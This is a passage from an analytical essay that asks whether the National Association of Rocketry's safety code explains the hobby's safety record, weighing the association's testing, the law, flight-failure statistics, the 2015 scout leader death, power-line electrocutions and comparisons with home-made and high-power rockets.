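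The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) has become vaguer about how often it routinely retests motors. Its older web page, *NAR Motor Testing*, specifies one retest in every five-year cycle, while its current page, *Rocket Motor Testing*, says only "from time to time". The NAR now also draws on a public website where any customer can log a failure. It accepts certifications from the Tripoli Rocketry Association, which has its own testing committee.

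Manufacturers help write NFPA 1125, so they could in principle weaken it. The National Association of Rocketry's *Unofficial Record of Change Proposals and their Disposition* (2010), which covers one revision meeting, gives mixed evidence on this. One manufacturer had asked to label a G motor with an average thrust 20 newtons below what the testers had measured. Average thrust helps decide whether a motor counts as high-power. The committee realised that its labelling rule was circular and could not prevent such a label, and voted for an enforceable rule.

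At the same meeting, the committee voted to raise the maximum casing temperature for high-power motors from 200°C to 220°C, after NAR testers had found a few with casings at or near the limit. The committee had evidence from a metallurgist's review that less than an hour at about 225°C would not harm the casing in the long term. It also rejected a proposal to require instructions in Spanish as well as English, preferring to leave that to manufacturers.

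### Which laws require the tests

The National Association of Rocketry claims that both state and federal law require independent testing before a motor goes on sale. State law does in at least some places. New Jersey prohibits the sale or use of any model rocket that the state has not certified, and automatically accepts the NAR's certification. Connecticut has adopted NFPA 1125, and California's fire marshal runs a separate testing programme. The International Fire Code also refers to NFPA 1125, but the clause that shockie quotes covers storage, handling and use, and does not mention sale.

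The federal half of the claim is doubtful. Federal transport rules require safety tests and a hazard classification before anyone ships a motor, but these are meant to protect people handling the cargo, not to check whether the parachute charge fires on time. The federal exemptions for hazardous products, airspace and explosives limit motors and rockets but don't require independent tests.

### What the federal exemptions demand

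Federal law bans toys that expose children to hazardous substances, which would normally include rocket propellant. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Exemptions from classification as banned hazardous substances* (2014) let shops sell model rocket motors to children on certain conditions. The motor must:

- light electrically
- contain no more than 62.5 grams of propellant and deliver less than 80 newton-seconds, the top of class F
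- come preloaded in a paper or similar non-metal tube that will not break into sharp pieces
- be incapable of igniting spontaneously or bursting in normal use
- carry no explosive charge except a small one to release the parachute
- have adequate directions and warnings on the label.

Buyers of more powerful motors, or any with a metal casing, must be at least 18.

When a company called Centuri wanted such an exemption for two rocket-powered toy cars that ran along a tether, the Consumer Product Safety Commission considered what would happen if a child left the tether off (*Exemptions From Classification as Banned Hazardous Substances*, 2003). The smaller car, with an A motor, usually just flipped onto its back, but the larger one, with a D motor, could have seriously endangered anyone in front of it. The commission allowed only the smaller car, and the NAR supported that limit. The commission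 did find that the children were old enough to read and heed the instructions, but it didn't rely on that alone.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Amateur Rockets* rules set limits on weight, propellant and materials much like those in the safety code. Fliers who stay within these limits don't need prior approval or have to notify air traffic control, as long as they do not endanger people, property or aircraft.

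The exemption used to cover only rockets weighing up to 16 ounces, or about 454 grams. The NAR and the manufacturers' trade association petitioned to raise the limit to 1,500 grams, and the FAA noted in its 1992 proposal that they based their case on the NAR's own studies. The FAA (1994) accepted the heavier rockets but required fliers to notify it before launching them, a requirement it has since dropped. The NAR's safety code had allowed rockets of that weight since 1988, about six years before the government did.

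The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) exempts model rocket motors with up to 62.5 grams of propellant from explosives rules (ATF, *Exemptions*). The exemption covers only the motor. According to ATF (2006), the limit goes back to a 1981 exemption for toys with a "small charge" of propellant, which left the bureau to decide what amount counted as small.

The NAR and Tripoli fought the bureau in court for nine years over whether it could treat ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, the most common modern propellant in hobby motors, as an explosive. In January 2009 the bureau was still restating its 62.5-gram limit in a new rule (ATF, 2009). The associations won later that year, and hobbyists no longer need a federal explosives permit for rocket motors of any size. This mainly helped high-power fliers, because most model rocket motors were already exempt. The dispute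 was about the legal status of a propellant, so the victory is poor evidence that good conduct earned the hobby more freedom.

Federal law sets no minimum age for buying most model rocket motors. Estes listed four states that did in 2012:

| State | Minimum age to buy smaller motors | Minimum age to buy larger motors |
|---|---|---|
| California | 14 (up to D) | 18 |
| New Jersey | 14 (up to C) | 18 |
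| North Dakota | 10 (up to D) | 14 |
| Rhode Island | 16 | 16 |

California and New Jersey also let children of 12 and 13 use motors under adult supervision in an educational programme. New Jersey requires a parent's written consent for buyers under 18. New Jersey and Rhode Island previously set the minimum age at 21.

### Did the code earn the hobby its freedom?

Estes credits the federal exemptions mainly to the safety record of its rockets and the tested quality of its motors. Estes had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it also quotes a 1979 letter from Canada's chief inspector of explosives, who gave similar reasons for deregulating model rocketry there. The inspector knew of no disabling accident in approved activities and thought the motors posed no significant hazard even if people abused them. The safety code could have helped prevent accidents, but a motor's hazard depends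 on its manufacturer.

The FAA's decision to accept heavier rockets is better evidence for this view. The NAR had studied them and changed its own rule first, and the government then relaxed its rule and later removed the notice requirement. Rhode Island and New Jersey also lowered their age limits, which looks like growing trust, though Estes does not explain why they did it. If Kukowski had not had a safety programme to describe in the 1960s, the fire officials might well have passed the resolution against the hobby.

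But he obtained a role in discussions with officials who were writing a law. Fire officials accepted model rocketry on terms that would apply to everyone, and regulators attached most of the other conditions to the product. The limits on motors bind manufacturers that stay out of the NAR and protect customers who haven't read the code. The law probably deserves much of the credit that people give the code for the safety of motors, the most dangerous part of the hobby. The law is a less convincing explanation for safe behaviour in the field, where officials are rarely present and a fine may be only $100.

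Nobody seems to have published a comparison of accidents before and after each state adopted the fire code. Even so, the dates are evidence against treating the safety code as a purely voluntary success. The NAR's rules operated without a fire code backing them for at most about ten years, from 1958 to 1968, and they still allowed home-made motors for at least part of that time.

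## Flight, injury and death records

Most claims about the safety of model rocketry depend on the number of launches, which the National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Information* page gives as more than 500 million since 1957. The association's undated leaflet *Sport Rocketry* adds that the flight of a rocket had never killed anyone, which was true, as far as anyone knows, until November 2015.

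### Where the 500 million comes from

The total must be an estimate, because nobody records the flights that children make in parks. The NAR doesn't explain who made the estimate or how. An estimate could start from motor sales, since a single-use motor can fly only once, but only the manufacturers know their sales, some motors are never used, and some rockets burn several at once. For evidence about safety, the NAR refers officials to a booklet by Stine, *Forty Years of Model Rocketry: A Safety Report* (1997).

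Estes concedes on its help page *Is model rocketry safe* that nobody can know exactly how many model rockets have flown, but it claims more than 500 million launches for its own motors since 1958. In 2012 it put that figure at more than 325 million. Even if the help page dates from 2026, the increase would require about 12 million launches a year on Estes motors. The NAR gives roughly that figure for the whole hobby worldwide, so Estes has probably adopted the association's total as its own. In a recent flyer for schools, Estes repeats the 500 million and the 12 million a year and refers readers to the NAR's website. The two organisations' figures therefore count as one source.

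The NAR's flight total has also stayed about the same. Its leaflet gives "well over 500 million flights" and probably dates from before late 2009, because it mentions explosives licences that a court victory that year made unnecessary. In January 2026 the NAR was still giving the total as over 500 million. At 12 million flights a year, it should have grown by nearly 200 million in between.

One death in 500 million flights is an extremely low rate, and even if the NAR has overstated the number of flights tenfold, one in 50 million is still very low. The uncertainty about the number of flights matters much more in comparisons with other hobbies. In 2012, Estes said that model rocketry had a better safety record than kite flying, but it gave no figures for either.

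### How often flights fail

The NAR has much better data on failed flights, because range staff at organised launches can record what happens to each rocket. In 2005 it carried out a study of range safety, and a special committee led by Jay Apt wrote the final report, *Launching Safely in the 21st Century*. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), a set of training slides for range safety officers, gives the results of a review of 6,169 flights from the same year. Of these, 523 failed:

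523 ÷ 6,169 ≈ 8.5%

That is about one flight in 12. Rockets with more than one motor failed roughly twice as often as simple ones.

| What went wrong | Share of the 523 failures |
|---|---|
| Rocket came apart, so that one section fell without a parachute | 28% |
| Rocket fell nose first with nothing to slow it (a "lawn dart") | 23% |
| Rocket was unstable under thrust | 19% |
| Parachute failed | 16% |
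| Motor burst | 6% |
| Rocket lost its nose cone and fell open end first (a "core sample") | 5% |
| Rocket broke up under thrust | 2% |
| Motor came loose | 1% |

Recovery system failures make up nearly three quarters of the total. Most of the rest happened while the motor was burning, usually because the rocket was unstable.

The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) checked these results against two independent sets of 4,546 and 9,622 flights, but does not give a separate failure rate for either. *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (NAR, 2017) describes a review of "over 20,000 flight reports in 2006-2010" with the same 8.5% failure rate, and reprints the chart of 523 failures. The three earlier sets total 20,337 flights, so this is probably the same evidence with different dates rather than a second study that confirmed the first.

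NOVAAR, an NAR section in Virginia, later analysed the cards for all 5,092 flights on its range from 2007 to 2009. It had marked 374 of them, or 7.3%, as unsafe. Recovery problems accounted for 230 of the 374, while 54 motors burst, 41 rockets were unstable and 26 broke up. Motors burst on about 1% of all flights, twice the share in the 2005 review.

These rates may not hold for the whole hobby. NOVAAR had the most trouble with D to G motors and with rockets of more than one stage. A child is more likely to fly a simple kit on an A or B motor, which probably fails less often, but nobody checks the child's rocket before launch.

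In the 2005 review, about 120 of the 6,169 flights, or one in 51, ended as lawn darts. If the rate across the hobby were a tenth of that, 500 million flights would have produced about a million lawn darts, yet only one is known to have killed anyone.

So reliable rockets can't explain the hobby's low death rate. When a rocket fails, there is usually nobody in its way, because people stand back from the pad and the field is mostly empty. Luck has helped too. The National Association of Rocketry tells its safety officers that "probability may be on our side" for strikes on people, but that strikes on vehicles and buildings are too common.

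The weight limit gives less protection than the clear field. A falling rocket's capacity to injure depends largely on its kinetic energy:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

The NAR calculates that a one-pound object travelling at 100 feet per second has 210 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 150 for a batted baseball. By the same formula, a model rocket at the 1,500-gram limit would have about 700 joules at that speed. The NAR gives 750 joules for a .357 Magnum bullet. The comparison with a bullet exaggerates the danger, because a cardboard tube crumples and spreads the blow over a larger area, but a rocket that meets every limit in the code can still be heavy enough to kill.

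The 2005 study also led the NAR to rewrite some rules. A forum thread, *NAR recommend "Safe practices" "Launching Safely in the 21st Century"*, quotes one of its proposals. When the wind is above 5 miles per hour, the launch rod or rail would have to be long enough for the rocket to reach four times the wind speed before leaving it. The reason is that a slow rocket meets a crosswind at a steep angle, which makes it less stable and turns it away from vertical:

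angle = arctan(wind speed ÷ rocket speed)

A rocket that leaves the launch rod at four times the wind speed has an angle of attack of 14 degrees. In an example from the NAR's training slides, a rocket leaves a three-foot rod at 45 miles per hour in a 10-mile-an-hour wind, and the angle is 13 degrees. A six-foot rod lets it reach 60 miles per hour, which reduces the angle to 9 degrees.

Self-regulation worked well here. The association counted its own failures, worked out a cause and proposed a rule that a flier can check with a tape measure and a simulation. But the rule was for high-power rockets, and the NAR says the study mainly changed its high-power code. The association certifies the adults who fly those rockets, so it already had the most influence over them.

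### The death of a scout leader in 2015

On 14 November 2015 a falling rocket killed Michael Bentley, a 50-year-old scout leader, at a Boy Scout rocketry weekend in Johnson Valley, California. Ted Cochran, then president of the National Association of Rocketry, described the accident in a statement to members. Scouts were flying small rockets for a merit badge, and adults often flew larger ones at the same event. Bentley and another adult launched two rockets at once, in a "drag race". While Bentley watched his own, the other rocket arced over, came down without a parachute and hit him in the face.

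The accounts differ in some details. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Highland Man Killed When Struck in the Face With Homemade Rocket*, the sheriff's department said Bentley was watching a friend's rocket and lost sight of it. The department also called the rocket homemade, which may refer only to its body. Cochran said the rocket was about four feet long and four inches across, had a cardboard tube and a plastic nose cone, and flew on one or more black powder motors, though he did not know which.

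To the NAR's knowledge, no member of either national association had taken part. Cochran wrote that the NAR had "no standing in the matter except as concerned and experienced enthusiasts". He could talk to witnesses and the police, but could not compel them to answer. The police were not pursuing a criminal investigation, so he expected many questions to remain unanswered for some time.

One of those questions was whether the fliers had followed the safety code. Cochran thought the wind was probably within the limit, that people stood at or close to the required distance, and that both rockets probably met the limits on weight and power. But nobody saw a parachute at the scene, and at least one person reported damage to the rocket before the flight. The flier broke the code if the rocket had no recovery system, but he may have followed every rule if it had one that failed. Cochran could not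 say whether a safety officer at an NAR launch would have let the rocket fly.

This uncertainty is an easily overlooked drawback of member-only enforcement. An association that cannot discipline outsiders also cannot investigate them, so it may learn least from accidents involving non-members. In the only known flight death in the hobby's history, the safety code's author could not establish whether anyone had broken the code.

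Clubs responded to the accident. ROC, a rocketry club holding its own launch about 25 miles away that weekend, described its changes in *November 14, First Anniversary of a Tragedy* (2016). It now angles rockets away from people so that a failed one should hit empty lakebed, sounds an extra horn if a rocket is coming down over spectators, and suspends the launch if rockets keep flying over them. Some of these changes came from guidelines that the Tripoli Rocketry Association had published before the accident, earlier the same month. Lubliner wrote in December 2023 that the NAR requires launch rods to tilt between 5 and 20 degrees away from the flight line, which is stricter than the general limit of 30 degrees from vertical.

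These precautions would have been useful in Johnson Valley, but they went to clubs that already had safety officers. For everyone else, Cochran could only ask members to offer help to new groups.

No published report of another flight death seems to exist as of late 2026. This is weaker evidence than an official count, because no agency appears to keep a register of rocketry deaths. Bentley's death became widely known because it happened in front of about two dozen people at a scout event, whereas a death in a back garden might have been reported only in the local paper.

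### Deaths at power lines

More people have died trying to retrieve their rockets. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) counted five electrocutions in the 15 years to 2017, all during attempts to retrieve rockets from power lines and none at an NAR or Tripoli launch. The NAR could still state in its public leaflet that no flight had killed anyone, because these people died after the flight was over.

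The National Association of Rocketry is more candid with its own safety officers. An earlier, undated version of its training slides, also titled *Safety in Sport Rocketry*, opens with a quiz on how many people have died as a result of the hobby in the past 15 years. The correct answer is at least four, all at power lines. One of the wrong answers is "No one has ever died doing sport rocketry."

In 2013 the National Association of Rocketry reported five deaths in the previous ten years, and in 2017 it reported five in the previous 15. Both counts can be correct if nobody died this way between the two presentations. Otherwise, the association may have copied the old number and changed the period.

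The rates depend on which period and which number of flights one uses. At 12 million flights a year, there would have been about 180 million in 15 years:

| Deaths | Number | Flights assumed | Deaths per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket strikes since the 1950s | 1 | 500 million | 0.2 |
| Rocket strikes in the 15 years to 2017 | 1 | 180 million | 0.6 |
| Electrocutions in the 15 years to 2017 | 5 | 180 million | 2.8 |
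| Electrocutions, if all five fell within ten years | 5 | 120 million | 4.2 |

The electrocution rate over 15 years is about 14 times the rate of deaths from rocket strikes over the hobby's whole history. Comparing both over the same 15 years is fairer and gives a ratio of five to one. Nobody seems to have published a count of earlier electrocutions. The true rates may also be higher, since the 12 million flights are worldwide and the NAR probably knows mostly about deaths in the United States.

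The safety code's rule against retrieving rockets from power lines would have prevented all five deaths if people had followed it. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) says that fliers often overlook this danger "because 'the safety code prohibits it'". In other words, people can stop thinking about a hazard once it is in the rules. Also, nothing in a rocket kit keeps a child from climbing after a rocket he has spent a week building. The NAR advises fliers to call the power company even for a model they no longer want, because it might attract children.

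That none of the five died at an organised launch looks like evidence for the associations' rules. It is weak evidence, though, because organised launches probably account for a small share of all flights. Suppose the share is 10%, and that these launches are no safer than flying anywhere else. The chance that all five deaths would happen elsewhere is then:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So the result would be more likely than not even if the rules made no difference. For that chance to fall to 5%, organised launches would have to account for about 45% of all flights. Out of 12 million flights a year, that is 5.4 million, or some 600 for each of the NAR's 9,000 or so members. Tripoli members and guests would fly some of these, but the number is still far too high to be plausible. Even if the difference were real, the choice of launch site might explain it, since a club can choose a site without power lines,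 while a child usually flies wherever there is a park.

### How much a record of no deaths can prove

Before 2015 the NAR could say that hundreds of millions of flights had killed no one. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much a record like this can prove. If each flight has the same small probability *p* of killing someone, the chance of getting through *n* flights without a death is:

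(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each flight has a probability *p* of causing a death, the chance of no deaths in *n* flights falls to about 5% when *np* reaches 3. After *n* flights and no deaths, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 500 million flights, that limit is one death in about 167 million. Counting Bentley's death raises the limit to roughly 4.7/*n*, or one death in about 105 million flights.

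The rule assumes that somebody noticed every death and that *n* is a real count. The flights that range staff actually recorded give a far weaker result. None of the 20,337 flights in the NAR's three sets can have killed anyone, since they all took place before the first known flight death. The limit from those flights alone is:

3 ÷ 20,337 ≈ 1 in 6,800

At that rate, 12 million flights a year would kill almost 1,800 people. Nobody could have missed that many deaths, so the real rate is obviously much lower. The evidence for this is mainly the absence of news about deaths, combined with a rough idea of how many people fly rockets. The association's careful records add little. This reasoning works well for deaths, which usually get reported, but poorly for unreported injuries such as burnt fingers.

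### Burns and other injuries

The hobby's critics have their best evidence on less serious injuries. *Model rocket engine burn injuries* (Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, 1994) found reports of 18 burns from model rocket sets and motors between 1975 and 1992 in a federal injury database. Children aged 11 to 15 were most at risk. The paper, published in an emergency medicine journal, describes two cases in detail and argues that the rules were inadequate because the industry set its own age limits. It recommends a proper minimum age and better labels.

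The database lists 18 burns in 18 years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects these reports from a sample of roughly 100 of the country's several thousand hospital emergency departments. If 18 is the raw number of reports, the national total was probably in the hundreds, but an estimate scaled up from about one case a year is very imprecise.

Scaling up also misses injuries that never reach an emergency department. A parent may treat a child's burn at home or take the child to a family doctor. Hospital staff may record a rocket burn under fireworks or toys. A study of burns leaves out other injuries. UC ANR's *Clover Safe #73 Model Rocketry Safety*, from the University of California's youth programme, lists bruised or scratched eyes and cut fingers as typical injuries of the hobby, along with burns to the hands and arms.

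The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and its critics both point to misuse, but they disagree about whether a safety system should get credit for rules that its least careful users ignore. The NAR says that injuries are rare, usually minor, and almost always the result of someone ignoring the basic precautions, which it takes as evidence that the rules work when people follow them. Lynch and colleagues say that children in the age group most at risk often misuse the products. They conclude that many 12-year-olds will not follow the rules, so the law should restrict who can buy the motors.

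Governments mostly sided with the hobby, and two states later lowered their age limits. Regulators would probably have been stricter if the burns had been common or severe. This evidence is indirect, though, and officials may have had no better numbers than Lynch and colleagues.

A defective rocket can injure someone even if they follow every promise in the safety code. In September 2007 Estes recalled about 80,000 X-15 rockets because a ring that held the motor in place could come off, causing the rocket to fall without its parachute. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Risk of Impact Injury Prompts Recall of Estes-Cox Model Rockets* (2007) lists 32 reports of failure, including one in which a falling rocket hit a customer's arm and the customer needed surgery.

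The recall also suggests that people report few failures. Estes received one report for every 2,500 rockets it sold, while range staff who watched every flight recorded a failure in about one of every 12 flights. The figures are not directly comparable because the recall concerned one fault in one kit and each customer could fly the rocket many times. Still, a parent whose $16 rocket lands too hard is more likely to throw it away than to write to the manufacturer.

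### Members and non-members

None of these records compares NAR members with other fliers. The 2005 review and NOVAAR's flight cards cover organised launches, where guests fly alongside members. The hospital reports mainly cover the general public, and the published figures do not show which patients were members. The electrocution count is broken down by who ran the launch, but not by whether the victims had signed the pledge.

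A useful comparison would need flight and injury counts for each group, adjusted for rocket size. Members fly larger rockets, often beside a crowd, so they could have more accidents per flight than children with small kits even if the code makes them much more careful. The NAR's insurer presumably knows how many claims members have made, but nobody appears to have counted flights or injuries among the children and parents who make up most of the hobby.

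## Comparisons with home-made rockets, high-power rockets and model aircraft

Without separate injury figures for members and non-members, the best remaining evidence comes from similar hobbies. Amateurs who mixed their own propellant show how dangerous small rockets were without factory-made motors. High-power fliers use factory-made motors, but their rockets could easily kill someone. Model aircraft fliers already had a member code much like the NAR's when cheap drones brought in many newcomers who had never heard of it. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a safety code, because the people, the equipment and the law also differed.

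### Casualties from home-made rockets

In 1966, Time printed an NAR estimate that, eight years earlier, home-made rockets had been "killing or maiming one out of every seven" young people and laymen who tried to mix fuel and fire a rocket. The magazine did not explain how the NAR made the estimate.

The figure probably came from the American Rocket Society, the professional body that condemned amateur propellant experiments in 1959. An undated Time report from around that period describes the society's 76-page booklet of dangers, which advised amateurs to stop. The society had first hoped that scientists and military men could make the hobby safe by supervising it, but then decided that the hobby had grown too big and too dangerous. It estimated that there were about 10,000 amateurs, and that 162 of them had been seriously injured in a sample period of six weeks. Over a year, that would be:

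162 × 52 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,404 injuries

1,404 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 14%, or about one in seven

If this was the source, the estimate had changed by the time the NAR repeated it. The society had estimated the yearly risk of serious injury, but the NAR's version included deaths and didn't say that the risk was per year.

Nobody could have counted the amateurs. A boy stuffing match heads into a pipe in his garage belonged to no club, and his parents might not have known what he was doing. If there were really 50,000 like him, the yearly risk was one in 36. The six weeks may also have been unusual, for instance if they fell in the school holidays, but the society could easily have missed injuries that families kept quiet. The society wanted amateurs to stop, and the NAR was promoting the alternative, so neither had much reason to question a frightening number.

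These errors are still too small to explain the gap in injury rates between home-made and model rockets. Even if there had been 100,000 amateurs, ten times the society's estimate, one in 71 would have suffered a serious injury each year. At that rate, the million people who fly model rockets each year, by Estes's count, would suffer about 14,000 serious injuries annually. The burn reports that Lynch and colleagues found suggest hundreds nationally over 18 years.

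NAR membership cannot explain a gap that size, since nearly all model rocket fliers are outside the NAR. Nor can the NAR's 1958 code, because Stine still allowed readers to make motors under supervision. But almost every later flier, member or not, had a factory-made motor in a light body. James Kukowski, then the NAR's executive director, told Time that if a motor exploded in a rocket of wood and paper, "you get nothing but confetti."

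### Societies that made their own motors

Some amateurs said they had made motors for years without hurting anyone. In a September 1958 Popular Mechanics article, Joseph Brown described the Reaction Research Society, a southern California group whose members were mostly teenagers. They packed powdered fuel into steel or aluminium tubes, which the NAR's later code would forbid. In 15 years the society had tested and launched more than 300 rockets, and Brown called its accident record "without a blemish".

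On a typical day, only about half of the 10 to 15 rockets the society launched were complete successes, and occasionally one exploded in the air. By comparison, about one flight in 12 failed at the organised NAR launches reviewed in 2005. The society's members avoided injury by assuming that every rocket might go wrong. Spectators crouched in trenches behind earth banks, 1,000 feet from the pad, and the crew fired from a concrete blockhouse. The society let nobody leave shelter during a flight and reserved the right to remove any visitor.

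The Pacific Rocket Society, which had helped build the test site, also had a committee that inspected every rocket two weeks before the launch, according to Science and Mechanics' *How and Where to Fire Rockets Safely* (1958). If the committee suspected that a builder's "secret" fuel was dangerous, it opened the rocket to look, and it could refuse to let him fly. Members had a selfish reason to support this, because rockets had caught fire on the launching rack and damaged it, which ended the day's flying for everyone else.

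The firing circuit had a safeguard that survives in the modern safety code. Before walking out to connect the igniter, the man responsible pulled a plug from the control panel and pocketed it, so nobody in the blockhouse could fire the rocket while he stood beside it. A model rocketeer's removable launch key serves the same purpose.

How much can a clean record of 300 rockets prove? By the rule of three, it is consistent with an injury rate as high as one in 100 launches, so it cannot show that these rockets were anywhere near as safe as model rockets. But it does suggest that the society was much safer than the average amateur. Suppose it had 20 active builders in a typical year, which makes 300 builder-years. At the American Rocket Society's rate, about 42 of them would have been seriously hurt. Even at a tenth of that rate, the expected number is about four, and the chance of no injuries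 is:

e^(−4.2) ≈ 1.5%

So either the rules worked, the society attracted unusually careful people, or it forgot some accidents. Humphreys makes the same claim for both Californian groups in *Micrograin Rockets*, a manual that the society put online in 2017, and credits "strict supervision" by experienced members. He belonged to both groups, so his account is not independent.

The Tripoli Rocketry Association makes a similar claim about its early years, which weakens the case for written rules. It began in 1964 as a club of schoolboys in Pennsylvania. Over the next decade they built metal rockets fuelled by zinc and sulphur or by sugar and potassium nitrate, some of which failed catastrophically. The association says that nobody was ever injured, and that this was "before there was a true safety code". If that is right, care and luck were enough for a small group of friends. But a club that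 had seriously injured a member would probably not have survived to publish a history, so the accounts of surviving clubs make rocketry without written rules look safer than it was.

This kind of supervision was also hard to extend to all teenagers, whereas a factory could send its motors to any of them. The Reaction Research Society needed a 40-acre site in the Mojave Desert, about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Most teenagers had no such place, and Brown reports that Connecticut had banned amateur rocketry altogether.

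### The fliers who outgrew the NAR

The NAR's early weight limits of about a pound for the rocket and four ounces for the propellant suited children. By the 1970s some of those children had grown up and wanted larger rockets. Pearson recalls in *The LDRS Story* that he took up the hobby at 13 and was bored with its kits and contests by 22. He and others strengthened ordinary kits, tied motors into clusters, and bought new motors from small firms, some of which also supplied military and industrial customers.

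They did some of this at NAR launches without telling the association. At a regional meet early in 1980, several fliers flew overweight rockets with uncertified class F to H motors. Word got out, and at that year's national meet an NAR official questioned Pearson and another member of his club. In 1981, after 14 years as a member, Pearson let his membership lapse so that he could fly what he liked. An NAR official later told him that leaving was probably the best way to do it.

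Pearson then organised a launch for large rockets near Medina, Ohio, in July 1982. He called it LDRS, for "Large and Dangerous Rocket Ships", and obtained a federal aviation waiver that made it legal. The NAR's magazine listed the event in May, before its editor realised what kind of launch it was. In June the magazine announced that the launch would include "intentional amateur activity" and urged members to stay away. The rest of Pearson's account, reposted in a forum thread with whoster69, reproduces both notices.

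Forty-seven people came. The local club's newsletter published photographs of the event, and according to Pearson the NAR contacted every member who appeared in them and expelled several after disciplinary hearings. He also writes that over the next two years NAR officials tried to stop the event by contacting the local prosecutor, the police, the fire department and the federal explosives bureau, none of which stopped it.

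Pearson took part in the quarrel and later founded a high-power rocket company. The magazine notices support his account of the NAR's opposition, but his word is the only evidence for the expulsions. If he is right, the NAR was willing to use its strongest penalty, but it failed because the people expelled already wanted to escape the association's limits. The launch grew each year, while experienced members left the NAR to fly high power.

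By the third LDRS, the NAR had set up a commission to study larger rockets. NAR president Pat Miller came to watch the event, and Pearson says that Miller privately judged the craftsmanship and the running of the range better than at any NAR national meet he had attended. High-power fliers drafted guidelines and a proposed safety code for the commission, and Trip Barber, a prominent NAR member, tested the power of the new motors. The NAR then raised its model rocket limit to 1,500 grams. After a further study, which included a visit to the fifth LDRS, it adopted a separate code for high-power rockets.

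Pearson places the new weight limit before the fifth LDRS, in 1986, but the version of the code that contains it is dated 1988. Either he misremembers the timing or the NAR accepted the change before it revised the printed code.

Meanwhile, high-power fliers formed their own association. On 12 April 1985 a group met in Cincinnati to plan a national body, this time with manufacturers' support. According to the Tripoli Rocketry Association, they argued until nearly three in the morning and agreed on very little. They eventually expanded an existing Pittsburgh club of about 18 members. Tripoli incorporated in July 1986 and began issuing membership cards that gave holders legal access to a restricted category of larger motors. Its own safety code took effect on 1 January 1987.

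In one sense, a rival association drew fliers away with looser rules and forced the NAR to loosen its own, since the NAR accepted larger rockets only after failing to suppress them and losing members. But the NAR also tested the motors first, and high-power fliers seem to have run strict ranges. According to the sales description of Canepa's *Large and Dangerous Rocket Ships*, a history of the hobby, Tripoli's experience helped the NAR write its high-power rules. Fliers also needed federal permission for each site and manufacturers needed a legal market, which probably discouraged carelessness.

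### Certification for high-power fliers

High-power fliers can no longer escape the rules so easily by leaving. NAR's *High Power Rocketry* explains that shops cannot sell high-power motors to the general public. A buyer must have a certificate, which the NAR and Tripoli issue at three levels:

| Level | Motor classes | Largest total impulse | How a flier qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and I | 640 newton-seconds | Flies a rocket of that class and recovers it fit to fly again |
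| 2 | J to L | 5,120 newton-seconds | Makes a similar flight and passes a written test |
| 3 | M to O | 40,960 newton-seconds | Makes a similar flight after expert advisers have overseen the rocket's construction |

The legal basis is NFPA 1127, the National Fire Protection Association's code for high-power rockets, which dates from 1995 and which many states have adopted. *Code for High Power Rocketry* (2025), the current edition, has sections on certifying users and on the duties of range safety officers. The NFPA and the states rely on the rocketry associations to run the test flights, and the associations can adjust the certification standard. In June 2025 the Tripoli Rocketry Association announced changes to Level 3 after asking its advisers whether candidates should make more Level 2 flights first.

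Expulsion meant little to Pearson's friends, but a flier expelled from the NAR today can lose his legal supply of motors, because an NAR certificate is valid only while its holder remains a member. He might turn to the Tripoli Rocketry Association, since each association recognises the other's certificates, but its code is not much more lenient. Tripoli states that its rules for commercial motors meet or exceed both NFPA codes. Unlike the NAR, it lets qualified members fly motors they have made themselves.

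Organised launches add more checks. NAR's *Trained Safety Officer Program* (2012) tells officers to inspect the flier's membership card, confirm that the motor is certified, and pull on the fins and parachute cord. The guide also has a quick test of whether the motor is strong enough to get the rocket moving safely:

maximum liftoff weight in pounds = average thrust in newtons ÷ 25

The formula requires a thrust of at least five times the rocket's weight, so that the rocket leaves the launcher fast enough to be stable. A motor with an average thrust of 123 newtons is therefore limited to a rocket of about five pounds.

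High-power rockets need the extra rules because they carry so much energy. Training slides from the National Association of Rocketry describe one that went through an SUV with about 7,700 joules, ten times the energy of a .357 Magnum bullet. Another, flown in an attempt at Level 3 certification, came down with more than 15,000 joules near the people running the launch. Even a 40-pound rocket descending properly by parachute, at 30 feet per second, has as much energy as the bullet. The slides warn that "we may be flirting with disaster" when large rockets repeatedly land in the car park, even if they miss every car.

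Despite these near misses, nobody is known to have died from a high-power rocket strike at an NAR or Tripoli launch. Factory-made motors, which are also used in model rocketry, cannot be the main explanation here, because a motor that works properly can still drive a 40-pound rocket into a crowd. Distance, inspection and the power to refuse a flight must matter more. NAR's *High Power Rocket Safety Code* generally requires a site at least 1,500 feet across, or half the maximum permitted altitude if that is greater, so flights to 10,000 feet need a site nearly a mile across.

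This makes high-power rocketry better evidence than model rocketry that rules about conduct can prevent deaths. But the fliers are nearly all adults who have spent months building a rocket and passed a test, and they usually fly in front of officials. The law also makes them join an association, so their record is weak evidence of how well a code works when people can ignore it by not joining.

The rules have improved as the associations learned from failures. NFPA's *Code for High Power Rocketry* (2008) used the NAR's safety study to revise its rules on recovery systems, launchers, site sizes and spectator distances. The study's findings reached the fire code within about three years, and the resulting rules applied to members of either association in states that adopted the new edition.

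### Model aircraft and the arrival of drones

The closest match to the NAR is the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), which dates from 1936 and had more than 180,000 members in 2023. Its safety code is also a list of first-person promises. The *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023) has members agree to give way to aircraft with people aboard, keep the model in sight, avoid flying over unprotected people, and stay sober enough to control the model. A model above 55 pounds needs special certification. The handbook refers members interested in rockets to the NAR's code.

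For decades, flying a radio-controlled aeroplane was difficult. Beginners who tried it alone were likely to crash in the first minute, so they had good reason to find a club, where an instructor would teach them the rules along with the controls. The AMA's code bound only its members, but many newcomers learned from them because flying was difficult.

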